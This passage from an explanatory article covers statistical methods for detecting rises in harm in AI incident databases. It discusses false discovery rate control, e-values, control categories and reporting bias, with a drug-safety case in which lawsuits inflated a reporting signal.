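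For self-driving cars, "Online False Discovery Rate Control for Monitoring AI Incident Databases" uses crash reports that US regulators require. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, for which the paper had two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone gives a 2025 crash rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 per million miles, so the rate falls in both cases.

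Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots suggest the same pattern, but they are based on much weaker data. The researchers estimate that conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, and that harmful replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, harm per conversation fell by almost half, even though matching AIID entries rose from 2 to 12. To get these figures, they applied OpenAI's data for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, they put the probability that harm per use fell while use grew at only 59%, compared with 91% for self-driving cars.

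They also advise analysts to abstain if the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, or if experts cannot agree on one. Their software does not call a trend in a database if either period has fewer than three fully matching incidents. Under that rule, the AIID has too few incidents involving chatbots and self-harm to call a trend, since only two from 2024 fully matched. Three of their five worked cases ended without a classification: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Deliberate harms are especially difficult to classify because attackers do not announce their failed attempts, so nobody can count the opportunities for harm.

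An analyst can abstain from a category in any of the e-value procedures without weakening the guarantee, even after seeing the category's count, provided that the category is still included in the 24. Abstaining replaces the category's e-value with zero, which can only lower the e-value's mean.

### How lawsuits inflated a drug's signal

The size of a reporting bias can rarely be measured, but drug-safety databases record who filed each report. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million US reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9, which fell to 6.33 when they counted only reports from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases, and health professionals 148. At the time, patients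 were suing over bone and kidney injuries from the drug.

No correction for multiple testing would have caught this. Qi and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction across 432 drug ingredients and required four measures to agree, and tenofovir still passed. The database did contain that many reports, so the association was real, but it reflected law firms' activity more than harm to bones.

When Qi and colleagues excluded only the reports filed under the code for lawyers, 46 of the original 47 signals remained, because patients submit many of the reports that law firms solicit. Counting only reports from health professionals left 35 signals. This stricter filter can also discard real signals. It eliminated the signal for glutamine, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, because patients had filed all 22 of its cases.

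As lawsuits against chatbot companies multiply, AI incident databases could receive more reports even if harm has not increased. An analyst could check for this by repeating each test on only the incidents that a regulator, court or company has confirmed, and treating a flag with suspicion if it disappears.

### Denominators and comparison categories

Dividing by use removes the first of the three factors, but it leaves the recording probability in place and adds the error in the estimate of use. If the analyst assumes that use is constant when it has grown by half, the null hypothesis is wrong by the same factor as in the attention example. A cautious analyst can divide by the highest plausible estimate of use, which keeps the test valid but makes it less sensitive.

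Comparison categories can correct for a rise in recording across the whole database. The share test compares a category with all the others, but harm may have risen in some of those too. The analyst can instead choose in advance a set of control categories that attract similar coverage and whose harm should be stable. Suppose ten such categories normally have a combined 40 incidents a month and now have 60, while the category of interest has 11 instead of 4. If recording rose by the same proportion in all of them and harm did not change, each of the 71 incidents has a 1 in 11 chance (4 of the usual 44) of falling in the category of interest, and the p-value is 0.055. Without the controls, the p-value would be 0.0028.

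Qi and colleagues used 34 control drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines. In an undistorted database, the odds ratios for these drugs would be near 1, but the median was 0.16 because a few heavily reported drugs dominated the comparison. When the researchers removed the heavily reported drugs, the other estimates rose by a factor of about 2.35. Analysts can therefore use controls to detect a distortion as well as to correct for it.

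Controls do not help when only one category attracts attention. Qi and colleagues compared tenofovir with other drugs using only reports from patients with HIV, and its odds ratio was still 27.5. The lawsuits had recruited those same patients, so restricting the comparison to them did not remove the bias.

### A second source

Another database can serve as a check if its recording changes for different reasons. In Canada's drug-safety database, where lawyers had filed none of the osteonecrosis cases, tenofovir's odds ratio was 6.24 (three cases, 95% interval 2.0 to 19.4). In Japan's database, it was 10.5 (18 cases). Both are close to the American figure for health professionals and far below 157.9.

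An analyst who doesn't know which of two sources to trust can use the larger of their p-values or the smaller of their e-values. If harm has not risen and at least one source still records it as before, that source's e-value has a mean of at most 1, and the smaller of the two cannot have a higher mean. This holds under any dependence between the sources. Averaging the e-values works well for combining alternatives, but it lacks this guarantee because one inflated e-value can raise the average above the threshold.

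The drawback is that the weaker source limits what can be confirmed, and three Canadian cases could confirm very little. The AIID and the OECD's monitor are also a poor pair for this purpose, since Mengesha and colleagues think they draw on largely overlapping news sources, and a wave of press attention would affect both. Mandatory crash reports or police fraud statistics would be better second sources where they exist.

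### A null that allows for growth in recording

The analyst can also build a stated amount of recording growth into the null hypothesis. With a factor of 1.5, the null is that the category receives at most 6 incidents a month. Eleven incidents then have a p-value of 0.043. If the alternative is still a rate of 8, the e-value for *x* incidents is

(8/6)^x e^(−2),

which is 3.2 for 11 incidents, compared with 37.5 for the original null. It remains valid if recording goes up and down from month to month, as long as the rate never exceeds 6.

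The table's last column shows how many months an e-process needs to reach 240 if harm doubles, recording stays the same and the category receives a steady 8 incidents a month.

| Allowed growth in recording | Highest rate under the null | p-value for 11 incidents | e-value for 11 incidents | Months to flag a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.0028 | 37.5 | 4 |
| 1.25 times | 5 | 0.014 | 8.8 | 8 |
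| 1.5 times | 6 | 0.043 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 2 times | 8 | 0.18 | 1.0 | Never |

Allowing for a 1.5-fold rise in recording makes real increases in harm harder to detect, but it is not excessive for the AIID, whose quarterly intake grew by 47% in the nine months to mid-2026. Some of that growth may reflect real harm, and nobody knows how much. If it all came from recording and continued at the same pace, recording would more than double in 18 months, so the allowance has to grow with time.

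The analyst can publish the largest growth in recording that would leave each flag in place, instead of defending one assumed growth factor. At the 0.05 level, a count of 11 would still be flagged if recording had grown by up to 54%. With a Bonferroni correction for 24 categories at a target of 0.1, that limit falls to about 5%, while a count of 20 would still be flagged if recording had grown by a factor of about 2.5. Readers can then judge whether attention could have grown that much. Qi and colleagues did something similar for missing records of steroid use. They found that one drug's association would disappear if 10% of its cases were missing these records, while another's would disappear only at 94%.

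An allowance still fails when attention to one subject grows by more than the stated factor. In the American data, tenofovir's odds ratio was 25 times as high with everyone's reports as with health professionals' reports alone. No analyst would choose an allowance that large in advance, and a test that used it would detect almost nothing.

### Rises that recording hides

The probability that an incident is recorded can also fall. If it halves while harm doubles, the category still receives 4 incidents a month and no test flags the increase. This could easily happen to a harm that becomes common, because novel incidents are more likely to make the news. The thousandth voice-cloning scam is less likely to get an article than the first.

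Most of the remedies make it harder to detect harm when coverage falls. If the method allows for growth in recording, every category needs more reports to be flagged, including those that the press has stopped covering. The smaller of two e-values stays low if either source reduces its coverage. Control categories help only if their recording falls as well.

FDR control does not protect against mistaking a change in reporting for a change in harm. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too common or too private for incident reports, such as sexual deepfakes and conversations about self-harm. An analyst with these figures for even a few categories can check whether the rate of recorded incidents follows them.
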